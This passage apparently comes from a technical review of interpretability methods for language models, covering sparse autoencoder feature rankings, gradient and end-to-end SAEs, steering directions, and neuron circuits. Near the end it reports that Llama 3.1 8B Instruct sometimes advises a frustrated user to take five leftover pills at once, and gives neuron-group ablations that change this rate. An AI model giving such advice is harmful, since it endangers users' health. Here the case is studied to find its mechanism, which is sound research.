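Removing the probe's whole direction from the activation changed 18.1% of answers, but most of that effect does not come from the features most aligned with the direction. In a related test, Tiwari and colleagues ablated features that ranked high only for the probe. This moved the probe's reading about five times as much as ablating the shared features did, but changed fewer answers.

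The ranking by largest gradient left out activation, so its poor result does not show that gradient attribution fails. The table lacks an obvious comparison, gradient times activation, which did well for GradSAE in the same model.

### How very large activations distort the ranking

Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the measured effect of an ablation, which we have so far treated as the truth when judging scores, can also mislead. They trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random seeds, and ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they zeroed each one. On average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

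The cause is a few extremely large activations that many models produce on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel elsewhere. Suppose the activation is (120, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. Then

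120 × (1, 0) = 100 × (0.6, 0.8) + 100 × (0.6, −0.8)

If the dictionary uses the pair on the right, ablating the first feature leaves (60, −80), so the second coordinate changes from 0 to −80. The feature looks extremely important because removing it breaks the cancellation. Another training run can use a different pair. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction, which reproduced between 88% and 100% of the damage.

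Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features matter less than stable ones. Delisle and Tan see the same weak tendency across whole dictionaries. It reverses only at the very top of the ranking, but those are the features researchers use.

A TopK objective scores the two reconstructions in the example equally, as long as both fit within the limit on active features. A penalty on the size of the coefficients is smaller for the single feature, whose coefficient is 120, than for the pair, whose coefficients total 200. ReLU SAEs with such a penalty largely avoided the problem, and 95–100% of their top features recurred in other runs.

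The simplest remedy for an existing dictionary is to exclude from the ranking any features that point noticeably along the dominant direction. This removed less than 4% of features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred. In GPT-2, it also reduced the average measured importance of the top 50 from 0.097 to 0.013 nats of loss, so most of the apparent importance had come from the broken cancellations.

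The new rankings also improved steering, but not enough to make it reliable. Delisle and Tan picked five features from each top 50 and tried to switch the model between "is" and "are" by patching them. With the original ranking, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. After the exclusion, the success rates were 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was about 64% before and after. Neither Gemma 2 model they tested showed the reversal, so the reversal is unlikely to explain the Gemma 2 results above for GradSAE, the output score or the truth probe.

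### Does the model have another route?

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) attributes weak effects to the network having redundant pathways for the same task. Munigety trained a small SAE on 2,000 IOI prompts at layer 9 of GPT-2 small and found features that respond to a particular name when it is the correct answer. Ablating the feature for "Mary" lowers the logit difference on prompts where the answer is "Mary" and has almost no effect on others. The average drop for ten such features was 0.67. But ablating fifteen name features together lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98.4% of the prompts right.

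This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. Each prompt has one correct name, so most of the fifteen features are irrelevant to its answer. If the relevant feature contributes about 0.7 to the model's lead of 3.7, removing it will usually leave the answer unchanged, even if nothing else in the model compensates. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activation, compared with 99.7% for the full dictionary. Other features at the same layer may well carry information about the name, but that would reflect how the dictionary divides up the activation rather than separate pathways in the model.

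Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With ten features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

Rewording the prompts to end in phrases like "it was John who handed an apple to" left the name features strongly active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The share of the behaviour restored by patching the most important attention head barely changed, from 1.02 to 0.96. The model was apparently still solving the task in much the same way while depending less on these features. This suggests a problem with the features, which came from an SAE trained on only one sentence template.

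Removing features in many combinations can test for duplication within a layer. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features on each prompt, removed random subsets of them, and fitted a model that predicts the output by adding up one number per feature. They report the share of the variation that this sum does not explain. In the earlier example of duplication, the output is the larger of two units that both equal 1. If those units are features, the best sum predicts 0.25 with neither feature, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. This leaves a third of the variation unexplained, so strong duplication would be easy to detect.

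On verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the unexplained share was typically about 2% for SAE features, compared with 12% for random directions spanning the same space. This suggests that SAE features are better units than an arbitrary set of directions. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the predicted and actual effects of new subsets had an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding terms for pairs of features raised it to 0.996. Effects were less additive for recalling facts than for copying or verb agreement.

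These results make heavy duplication among the most active features unlikely on such tasks, but they do not rule out self-repair. If later layers undo 70% of every change, each feature's effect shrinks by the same proportion and the effects still add up. Ma and colleagues also left out the less active features, which could hold copies of the same information.

Of the three explanations, the choice of score has the best support. GradSAE changed only the score and found far more influential features in the same dictionary, and the weak results for probes came from scores that described the probe or ignored activation. Bad features are the better explanation for the unstable rankings in GPT-2 and probably for the name features that lost their effect under rewording. The evidence for redundancy is still mostly indirect. A stronger test on IOI would ablate every feature that carries the name "Mary"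 on a single prompt, first one at a time and then all together, and check whether the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects.

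## Learning features from gradients instead of activations

GradSAE uses gradients only to rank the features of a dictionary that has already been trained, so it can't identify something the prediction depends on if the dictionary has no feature for it. Other methods take the model's prediction into account when learning the features. Gradient SAEs and end-to-end SAEs learn a large dictionary without labelled concepts, while a newer group of methods learns a single direction for a concept that the researcher names in advance.

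### Gradient SAEs

Because the gradient usually predicts the effect of a reconstruction error better than the error's length does, Olmo and colleagues added it to the TopK rule. Instead of the k features with the highest encoder scores zᵢ, a Gradient SAE keeps the k features with the highest values of

zᵢ + β × zᵢ × |∇L · dᵢ|

where L is the model's loss on the next token, dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and β sets the weight of the gradient. The second term is the size of gradient times activation with a zero baseline, so the rule favours features whose removal would change the loss, whether up or down. The chosen features keep their ordinary coefficients, and the SAE still trains to reduce reconstruction error. The gradient influences training only through the selection. Features outside the top k receive no update, so the SAE has to learn to rebuild activations from directions that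 affect the output.

In the earlier toy model, suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary may use only one of the two axes. Ordinary TopK picks the first axis, which loses 57% of the logit difference. The log-probability gradient is (0.0147, 0.0586), so with β = 1,000 the two axes get scores of about 47 and 60, and the Gradient SAE picks the second. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000 for GPT-2. The derivatives along their features' directions averaged between 0.00002 and 0.00003, so even with this β the gradient term was typically only two to three times as large as the plain score.

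On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, Gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs, damaged the model's predictions slightly less, and had fewer dead features (34% against 43% with k = 32). The two differed most in steering. The researchers added each feature's direction to the activations on arbitrary text and measured the change in probability of the tokens whose unembedding columns best matched that direction. The average increase was more than five times as large for Gradient SAE features as for TopK features, with less effect on other tokens. The strongest features of the two SAEs were about equally strong, but the average was higher for Gradient SAEs because fewer of their features did nothing. Three human raters found the two kinds of feature similarly interpretable.

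This steering test has the same limits as the output score of Arad and colleagues, since it measures only the tokens that a feature promotes directly, and does so on unrelated text. Attribution raises another issue, because the loss depends on which token actually came next. The same activation can therefore have different active features in two texts that differ only in their next word. This is reasonable when explaining a token that has already been chosen, but strange when describing what the model computed before that token.

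### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, drop the reconstruction error altogether. They insert the SAE's output into the model, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimise

KL divergence between the original and new predictions + λ Σ zᵢ

The table compares three SAEs for GPT-2 small that degrade its predictions by similar amounts. The third is trained with an added penalty for changing the activations of later layers.

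| Training objective | Active features per token | Live features | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training needed less than half as many active features as ordinary SAE training for the same drop in model performance, which suggests that ordinary SAEs use many features to represent details that don't affect the prediction. But it took 2 to 3.5 times as long to run.

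One objection is that many activations lead to the same prediction. In the toy model, 1.75 × (0, 1) and 7 × (1, 0) both give a logit difference of 3.5, the same as the real activation of (3, 1). Both have a KL divergence of zero, and the penalty on coefficients favours 1.75 × (0, 1) because its coefficient is smaller. Attribution with this dictionary would then assign the whole logit difference to the second coordinate, although the first contributes 1.5 of the 3.5.

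Braun and colleagues raised this concern themselves and found evidence for it. Inserting the purely end-to-end SAE moved the activations of every later layer much further from their original values than inserting an ordinary SAE did. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different features. Penalising changes in later layers largely fixed both problems, and this version still needed far fewer features than an ordinary SAE.

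In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved GPT-2's activations along feature directions from each kind of SAE and measured how much the predictions changed. The purely end-to-end features had the smallest effect, even though they came from the SAE trained most directly on predictions. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these features point more evenly in all directions, while real activations vary mostly along some of them. Olmo and colleagues state this hypothesis more strongly, saying that end-to-end SAEs exploit space outside the typical activations. This evidence is limited because the experiment moved activations along features that were inactive in the text. The experiment also matched the SAEs by number of active features, which Lee and Heimersheim note may be unfair because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance with the same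 number.

Most of the benefit may not require full end-to-end training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This closed 20% to 50% of the loss gap between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. In Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat using both terms throughout, except with the fewest active features (k = 20), and took about half the time. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of the error in ordinary SAEs seems simple to remove.

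The SAEs trained on both terms throughout also scored notably lower on several SAEBench tests, including absorption and the test that changes a city's country but not its language. They also did worse on the two tests that Chanin's audit rejects, but the absorption and city results don't depend on those. Karvonen suggests that these SAEs may have found features that are closer to the model's own computation but harder for people to interpret. That is possible, but making the features depend more on the model's predictions hasn't yet made them better on most measures. The short final phase is easier to recommend for circuits, where it should shrink the error terms, although Karvonen did not test it on any.

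### Learning one feature from three signals

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, ask a narrower question. Given a concept named in advance, is it better to learn its direction from activations or from gradients? They start from examples in which one context can continue with two words, such as "he" and "she" after a sentence about a character. For each example i, let Fᵢ be a signal computed with the word that really occurred and Aᵢ the same signal computed with the alternative. The signal can be

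- the model's activations at the word itself;
- the gradient of the word's loss with respect to the activations just before it;
- the gradient of the word's loss with respect to the model's weights.

They turn the differences Dᵢ = Fᵢ − Aᵢ into a single feature in two ways. The simpler is an average,

d = (1/N) Σ oᵢ Dᵢ

where oᵢ is 1 or −1, chosen so that every difference points from "he" towards "she". The other is a tiny encoder and decoder with one hidden number z:

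z = tanh(w · S + b)

predicted difference = b′ + z w′

Here S is the signal for one of the words, and training minimises the squared error of the predicted difference. This resembles an SAE with a single feature, but it predicts the change between the two words instead of reconstructing its input. Combining three signals with two estimators gives six methods.

| Signal | Average | Encoder and decoder |
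|---|---|---|
| Activations | CAA | ACTIEND |
| Activation gradients | CAGA | AGIEND |
| Parameter gradients | CGA | GRADIEND |

CAA and GRADIEND already existed and differed in both signal and estimator, so comparing them directly could not show which of the two mattered.

For the gradient signals, the subtraction has a convenient consequence. The two losses share a context, so their softmax terms cancel:

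∇L(she) − ∇L(he) = −∇[logit(she) − logit(he)]

Apart from its sign, the averaged activation gradient is therefore the average gradient of a logit difference, which attribution patching also uses. Moving the model's weights along the averaged parameter gradient amounts to one step of fine-tuning on that logit difference. In the larger models, this update changes only the 1% of weights kept by a pruning step.

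### How the methods were scored

Detection tests whether a feature's score separates its class from neutral text and from rival classes. The score is the cosine similarity between the direction d and the example's signal for averaged features, and z for the others. Drechsel and Herbold compute four measures: the AUROC against neutral text, the lowest AUROC against any rival, and the shares of neutral and of rival examples that a fixed threshold correctly rejects. The detection score is the lowest of the four. For example, a feature that separates "she" from neutral text almost perfectly but from "he" with an AUROC of 0.6 has a detection score of at most 0.6.

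Intervention tests whether the feature can change the prediction. The researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations or the weights, and measure how much this raises the target's probability and how much the opposite change lowers it:

intervention = (average increase + average decrease) / 2

An intervention must keep 1/(1 + loss) on neutral text at 99% or more of its original value, which rules out interventions that simply break the model. A loss that starts at 3, for example, can rise to at most about 3.04.

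The study covers 15 tasks and ten models with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters. The tasks include the gender of a pronoun, the country of a city, the language of a text and IOI. For comparison, the study uses one feature per concept from existing SAEs for the same models.

### Activations detect, gradients intervene

Across the ten models, averaged activations were best for detecting concepts, and averaged parameter gradients were best for intervention. Interventions with averaged activation gradients worked about twice as well as those with averaged activations, so most of the advantage of gradients doesn't come from editing weights. The encoder and decoder were usually worse for detection than the average of the same signal, and they improved intervention only for activations.

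Interventions on SAE features had the weakest effects, with a mean score of 0.050. This means that adding or subtracting a feature typically changed the target's probability by about five percentage points.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives detection and then intervention scores for four tasks in Mistral 7B.

| Task | Averaged activations | Averaged activation gradients | Averaged parameter gradients | SAE feature |
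|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 0.997, 0.376 | 1.000, 0.254 | 1.000, 0.249 | 0.974, 0.297 |
| Country of a city | 0.999, 0.201 | 0.948, 0.333 | 0.979, 0.160 | 0.832, 0.105 |
| Language of a text | 0.914, 0.004 | 0.520, 0.005 | 0.587, 0.012 | 0.917, 0.003 |
| IOI | 1.000, 0.006 | 0.990, 0.406 | 1.000, 0.423 | 0.997, 0.010 |

The gradient methods work far better than the others on IOI. But for gender, intervening with averaged activations works best, and even the SAE feature works better than both kinds of gradient. None of the methods is effective for intervening on the language of a text.

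The IOI scores also need careful interpretation. On IOI and the four other algorithmic tasks, the researchers measure the increase and the decrease on the same prompts. If the correct answer starts with probability P, it can rise by at most 1 − P and fall by at most P, so the score can't exceed 0.5. A method can achieve much of that score just by making the model worse at the task. In one task, for example, the model has to continue a run of "yes" answers. In Pythia-70M, the parameter-gradient direction raised the probability of another "yes" by 0.106 and lowered it by 0.775. The limit on damage might not prevent this, because the neutral text for these tasks is ordinary prose, where a broken ability to copy may have little effect.

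### Is the comparison fair?

One reason to doubt the ranking is that the gradient methods used a signal very close to the test. Their direction is the average gradient of the logit difference between the two words, and the intervention score measures how far a change moves the probability of one of them. We would expect this direction to do well, just as we would expect a fine-tuning step to improve what it was trained on. The result is still useful for steering a model, but it is not evidence that the model uses these directions.

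The methods also use different positions in the text. Activations come from the word itself, after the model has processed "she", while gradients come from the position where the model predicts it. Detection is easier with activations because the word is already in the input. Intervention is harder because the change has to work before the word appears. Drechsel and Herbold reply that they had to take activations from the word itself, because before it appears both versions of the example have the same context and therefore the same activations, so the difference between them is zero.

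SAE features don't depend on these pairs, so the researchers could also choose them from activations just before the word. This raised the mean intervention score from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods. The gain was pronounced in Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, but absent in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers conclude that position may contribute to the advantage of gradients but doesn't fully explain it. That is fair for SAE features, but the test doesn't show how much position matters for averaged activations. One could check by comparing the activations before "she" in some texts with those before "he" in others, though the context would no longer be fixed.

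A more serious problem is how the study chose the SAE features. It ranked them by how much more active they were on the target class than on other classes and neutral text. This selects features that detect the class, and Arad and colleagues found that such features often have almost no effect when amplified. Summing as many as 128 of them changed the results only modestly. No one has yet tested features chosen from the same dictionary by their gradients, so the low score shows that this way of choosing SAE features is bad for steering but doesn't show that the dictionaries lack features that steer well.

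For SAE features and all three averages, the researchers also selected the single layer that worked best for detection and used it for intervention. Compared with using every layer at once, this changed the mean intervention score as follows.

| Method | Change in intervention score |
|---|---|
| SAE features | −0.020 |
| Averaged activations | −0.028 |
| Averaged parameter gradients | +0.013 |
| Averaged activation gradients | +0.072 |

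When every method used all layers, activation gradients lost most of their advantage over activations, while parameter gradients remained ahead. The twofold gain therefore depends on choosing layers well. A fairer test would choose each method's layer by its effect on held-out prompts.

Finally, the six methods learn from labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE trains without such labels, which is why Drechsel and Herbold call it an "untargeted reference". The comparison is reasonable for a researcher who already has a concept in mind, and learning the direction directly is more reliable than hoping that a dictionary contains it. But a targeted method can't reveal concepts that nobody thought to name, and finding those is much of the reason for training a dictionary. The study also didn't include Gradient SAEs or end-to-end SAEs, which use information about the prediction without labels.

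*Gradient Atoms* (2026) learns an unsupervised dictionary from gradients. It computes a training gradient for each document, rescales it to length 1 and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions. Each direction groups documents that would change the model's weights in similar ways. These groups could suggest concepts that a targeted method would miss, but they describe the effects of training documents rather than the contribution of an activation to one prediction.

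### Combining the two signals

If activations are better for detection and gradients are better for intervention, it makes sense to combine them. Drechsel and Herbold built a hybrid, HYBRIEND, whose encoder reads activations and whose decoder predicts differences in parameter gradients. They tested it on five models and eight tasks. It generally did better than the other encoder-decoder methods, but not consistently better than the simple averages.

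The hybrid's results on GPT-2 are uneven. On a key-value lookup task, it had an intervention score of 0.273, against 0.049 for GRADIEND and 0.005 for ACTIEND. On singular and plural pronouns, it scored 0.012, against 0.039 for GRADIEND and 0.127 for ACTIEND. The simplest alternative is to keep two directions for each concept, one for detecting it and one for changing it. This gives up on finding a single feature that does both, but these results give no evidence that the model has one.

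### What makes a direction able to change the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation of why a direction can detect a concept well and still fail to promote it. They measure a concept by the total probability of a set of tokens that express it. Let r be a vector with 1 for each of these tokens and 0 for all others, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to an activation. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the logits by about Jv and the concept's probability by about

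σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations and the correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by each token's current probability. The three factors are

- **capacity**, or how much the direction changes the logits relative to one another;
- **responsiveness**, or how easily the concept's probability can move in this context;
- **alignment**, or how well the change in logits favours the concept's tokens over others.

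In the toy model, adding 0.1 to the second coordinate raises the logit difference by 0.2. The favoured token has a probability of 0.971, so its responsiveness is √(0.971 × 0.029) = 0.169. The capacity is 0.2 × 0.169 = 0.034 and the alignment is 1. Multiplying responsiveness, capacity and alignment gives 0.0057, close to the true increase of 0.0052 in the token's probability. The direction (4, −1) has zero capacity, since 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = 0, although a probe could still use it to detect something.

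Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the median activation, capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 dimensions, or about 1% of the residual stream. Responsiveness also limited steering. As long as the steered text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the top 2.5%, so steering mostly favoured continuations that were plausible without it.

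Alignment depended heavily on context. For each activation, they calculated the direction that would best promote a given concept. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from another context achieved at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction for the current context, and less than 10% in early layers. This fits the finding by Hoang and colleagues that one SAE feature can have different effects on different prompts. It also limits what any fixed direction can do, including an averaged gradient.

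The position of the intervention matters for the same reason. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a direction for "green" has the most capacity at the last word, but its alignment is only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The estimated effect on the final prediction is 3.2 times as large when intervening at "green" as at the last word.

The factors must matter for very small changes, because their product equals the gradient. To see whether they also matter for larger changes, Shafran and Geva steered on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. When capacity was low and the other two were high, the concept's probability increased by 84% less than when all three were high. Low responsiveness reduced the increase by 95%, and low alignment could make the intervention suppress the concept.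 The same limits therefore apply at the strengths people use for steering, and any one of them is often enough to make an intervention fail.

This analysis helps explain why a probe can detect a concept accurately but steer badly. Training a probe rewards any direction that separates the examples, even if later layers don't respond to it. Shafran and Geva therefore trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for the concept. The median improvement in steering was 118% for Gemma 2 9B, 57% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 23% for Mistral 7B and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

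The trade-off between detection and intervention may therefore be smaller than Drechsel and Herbold's results suggest. The restricted probe learns from activations and uses gradients only to exclude directions that have little effect on the rest of the model. This seems to work more reliably than predicting one signal from the other, as HYBRIEND tries to do. However, the restricted probes often steered only about as well as the difference between average activations, so much of the gain may come from correcting a weakness specific to probes.

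## Neurons and dictionary features compared under the same score

Many comparisons between neurons and dictionary features changed more than the units. *Circuit Tracing*, for example, compared its transcoder features with neurons. But Arora and colleagues point out in their study of neuron circuits that it chose the neurons by how active they were and never ran its gradient-based tracing on them. Their study uses the same score for neurons and features, and changes only the units.

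### The verb agreement experiment

The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and the four verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. In the simplest, the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". In the others, extra words separate the subject from the verb ("The secretaries near the cars") or the verb belongs to a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"). Each prompt has a contrasting version in which the noun the verb agrees with changes between singular and plural.

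For each task, the researchers scored every unit on 300 pairs of prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then replaced all other units of the same kind with their averages and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They counted a neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. The dictionary features came from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Each SAE has 32,768 features, eight per activation dimension, while each MLP in the model has 14,336 neurons.

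The first score was integrated gradients with ten points. Under this score, circuits made of neurons (MLP activations, as defined in the first section) were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. This made them much closer in size to circuits made of SAE features, which were still somewhat smaller.

Switching to RelP, which freezes some of the model's multipliers and needs only one backward pass, closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP only slightly improved the circuits for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and it did not improve those for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

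Counting units this way favours the SAEs, because their circuits could include whole error terms as single units. The figure of 200 also leaves out attention, since this test ablated only MLP neurons and left the attention heads running. The heads also kept running for the SAEs on MLP outputs, so this doesn't bias that comparison, but the 200 neurons don't fully explain how the model chooses the verb.

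### Why MLP outputs make poor units

Earlier studies that found a large advantage for dictionaries, including the one by Marks and colleagues, treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. The MLP computes that output by multiplying the activations of its actual neurons by its second matrix.

That multiplication spreads each neuron's contribution over many coordinates. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and the output vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the MLP's output is (1, −1, 1, 1). The neuron adds (1, −1, 1, 1) to the output, which raises the logit difference by 4. Scoring by neuron gives one unit a score of 4, while scoring by output coordinate gives four units a score of 1 each, and a circuit needs all four to reproduce the neuron's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron's output vector has 4,096 coordinates.

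Each coordinate of the MLP's output also sums contributions from thousands of neurons, and these coordinates, like those of the residual stream, are not a privileged basis. An SAE learns its own directions, so we would expect it to do better than the coordinate axes. Its advantage shows that the axes are a poor choice of units, but it is weak evidence against neurons.

The attribution scores fit this explanation. Arora and colleagues found that scores for MLP activations were more spread out than scores for the other raw activations and had more extreme values, so a few units could account for more of the behaviour. The highest-scoring activations came from many layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were heavily concentrated in the last two layers. A circuit of output coordinates would therefore reveal little about how earlier layers identified the subject as singular or plural.

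### Do neurons keep up elsewhere?

The researchers repeated the experiment, calculating the scores with a baseline of zero instead of contrasting prompts. This is closer to how one would study ordinary text, which doesn't come with a matching contrast for every passage. MLP neurons now gave the smallest circuits of all the units tested, whether the researchers replaced the remaining units with their averages or with zero.

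They also tested two Gemma 2 models with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google. In the 2-billion-parameter model, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and neurons performed similarly to SAE features. Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 features to about 65,000 made little difference. The 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with the smaller dictionary.

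*Matryoshka Attribution* provides a further comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues scored MLP neurons, neurons together with attention heads, and Llama Scope features for MLP outputs on the same four agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks, three of which involve months, weekdays or hours. The table shows averages over the eight tasks. Circuits score well on CPR if they strongly favour the right answer, and on compactness if they are small and still choose it.

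| Score | Units | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | MLP neurons | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | MLP neurons and attention heads | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | SAE features | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | MLP neurons | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | MLP neurons and attention heads | 6.25 | 0.55 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | SAE features | 5.83 | 0.47 |

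Neurons do better than SAE features under both scores, but mostly by small margins. With Matryoshka Attribution, SAE features had a slightly higher CPR on verb agreement (6.72 against 6.50) but a lower CPR on arithmetic (4.95 against 5.94). Too little training may explain part of the difference, since a dictionary has more units to rank. After ten times as many training steps, the average CPR was 7.00 for neurons and 6.86 for SAE features. The largest gap in compactness also shrank, to 0.62 against 0.58, in the variant that trains more often on small circuits.

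Both measures use the percentage of units in the circuit. Since there are more SAE features than neurons, an SAE circuit can contain more units at the same percentage, so the use of percentages does not explain the neurons' lead.

With integrated gradients, the second study also reversed the first study's order, even on the same agreement tasks, where neurons had a CPR of 1.81 and SAE features 1.45. To calculate integrated gradients, the first study moved the activations between their two values, while the second blended the prompts. The first also replaced ablated units with average values, while the second used activations from the contrasting prompt. A lead that depends on such details is not a strong reason to prefer either kind of unit, and so far these SAEs have no clear advantage in circuit size.

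### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A small circuit is useful only if people can understand what its parts do, so Arora and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known result obtained with cross-layer transcoders. Anthropic had studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to ht0324's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, features for "Dallas" activate first, then features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model thus seems to work out the state before the capital, although it writes only the capital.

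The neuron study used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 50 questions of this kind. For each question, the researchers added up the five highest logits for the next token and used RelP with a baseline of zero to score every neuron's contribution to that sum. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. This left 257 neurons on the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the categories in Anthropic's account.

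Each group was tested by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' labels. With the "Texas" group suppressed, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

One neuron in layer 23 had an especially large effect. Its automatic label describes the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Varying only this neuron's activation, between zero and twice its normal value, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state (from "Austin" to "Texas", for instance) on most of the 50 questions. The neuron therefore seems to help with the last step, from state to capital, on many questions besides the one about Dallas.

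The two models appear to take the same two steps, which is striking because they are different models studied with different units. But the match between the six groups and Anthropic's categories is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers knew those categories when they picked 23 of the 257 neurons. Some of the labels also fit loosely. In the "Dallas" group, one of the two neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons has a label about words that end in "un".

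The steering test is stronger evidence for the groups than the labels are, but it was lenient because the researchers chose a separate multiplier for each group. They also did not report what happens when only the 23 neurons, or only the 257, keep their normal activations. The results show that five of the groups can change the answer, but not that the whole set is enough to produce it.

The researchers also removed 12 neurons from the circuits by hand because these appeared in every dataset and at many positions. They reasoned that neurons that are always active carry no task-specific information. This is plausible, but using a contrasting prompt as the baseline would have removed any neuron with a constant activation automatically.

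### Grouping and labelling neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of this manual work with an automatic procedure that describes each neuron by two lists of numbers. The first list gives the contribution of each word in the prompt to the neuron's activation, and the second gives the neuron's contribution to the logit of each likely next token. The procedure groups neurons together if they are similar to each other on both lists.

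The procedure combines the two similarities by setting any negative value to zero and taking the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b). Suppose two neurons both depend on the word "Dallas", with an input similarity of 0.9, but affect the output differently, with an output similarity of 0.1. Their ordinary average would be 0.5, while the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, so that the output similarity is negative, the combined similarity is 0.

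If a group contained neurons with opposite effects, ablating it would make it look unimportant. On the capitals questions with 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under simpler clustering methods.

A language model then describes each group. As with labels for dictionary features, a description's score is the correlation between the actual numbers and those another model predicts from the description. On eight groups that researchers assembled by hand, the language model's descriptions of inputs scored about as well as a human expert's (0.77 versus 0.78), and its descriptions of effects scored better (0.81 versus 0.65). But the language model had an advantage, because only the best of its 20 attempts counted.

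The researchers ran the procedure on the capitals questions and then set each group of neurons to zero. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Zeroing most groups made little difference, but zeroing one labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing another, labelled "capital city first token", changed the top answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%.

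This is better evidence for the two-step account than the six hand-picked groups, since the procedure did not start from Anthropic's categories. However, the two steps did not separate equally well on every question. The "capital city first token" group had a similar role in two other examples, where setting it to zero made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento" and "Georgia" (with a probability of 96.5%) instead of "Atlanta". But setting the "Los Angeles California" group to zero left the probability of "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points lower than when the researchers removed irrelevant groups. Either other neurons also carried the information about California, or the model relied less on that step.

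The Atlanta example also shows how such groups can help explain a mistake. The model ranked "Georgia" first after nearly every ablation, so it probably gave that answer before any ablation. Of the ablations shown, only removing a group labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" first, with 43.6% against 34.0% for "Georgia".

Arora and colleagues also applied *ADAG* to a case with no earlier circuit to reproduce. When a user complains about "ridiculous" advice and says there are five pills left over, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking them all at once. They traced circuits for more than 150 versions of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then changed the activations of one group at a time and had another model judge 50 responses.

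| Group | Neurons | Harmful responses with the group at zero | Harmful responses with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pills safety redirect" | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| "Ridiculous-to-introductory" | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| "Urgent medication reminders" | 51 | 0% | 52% |

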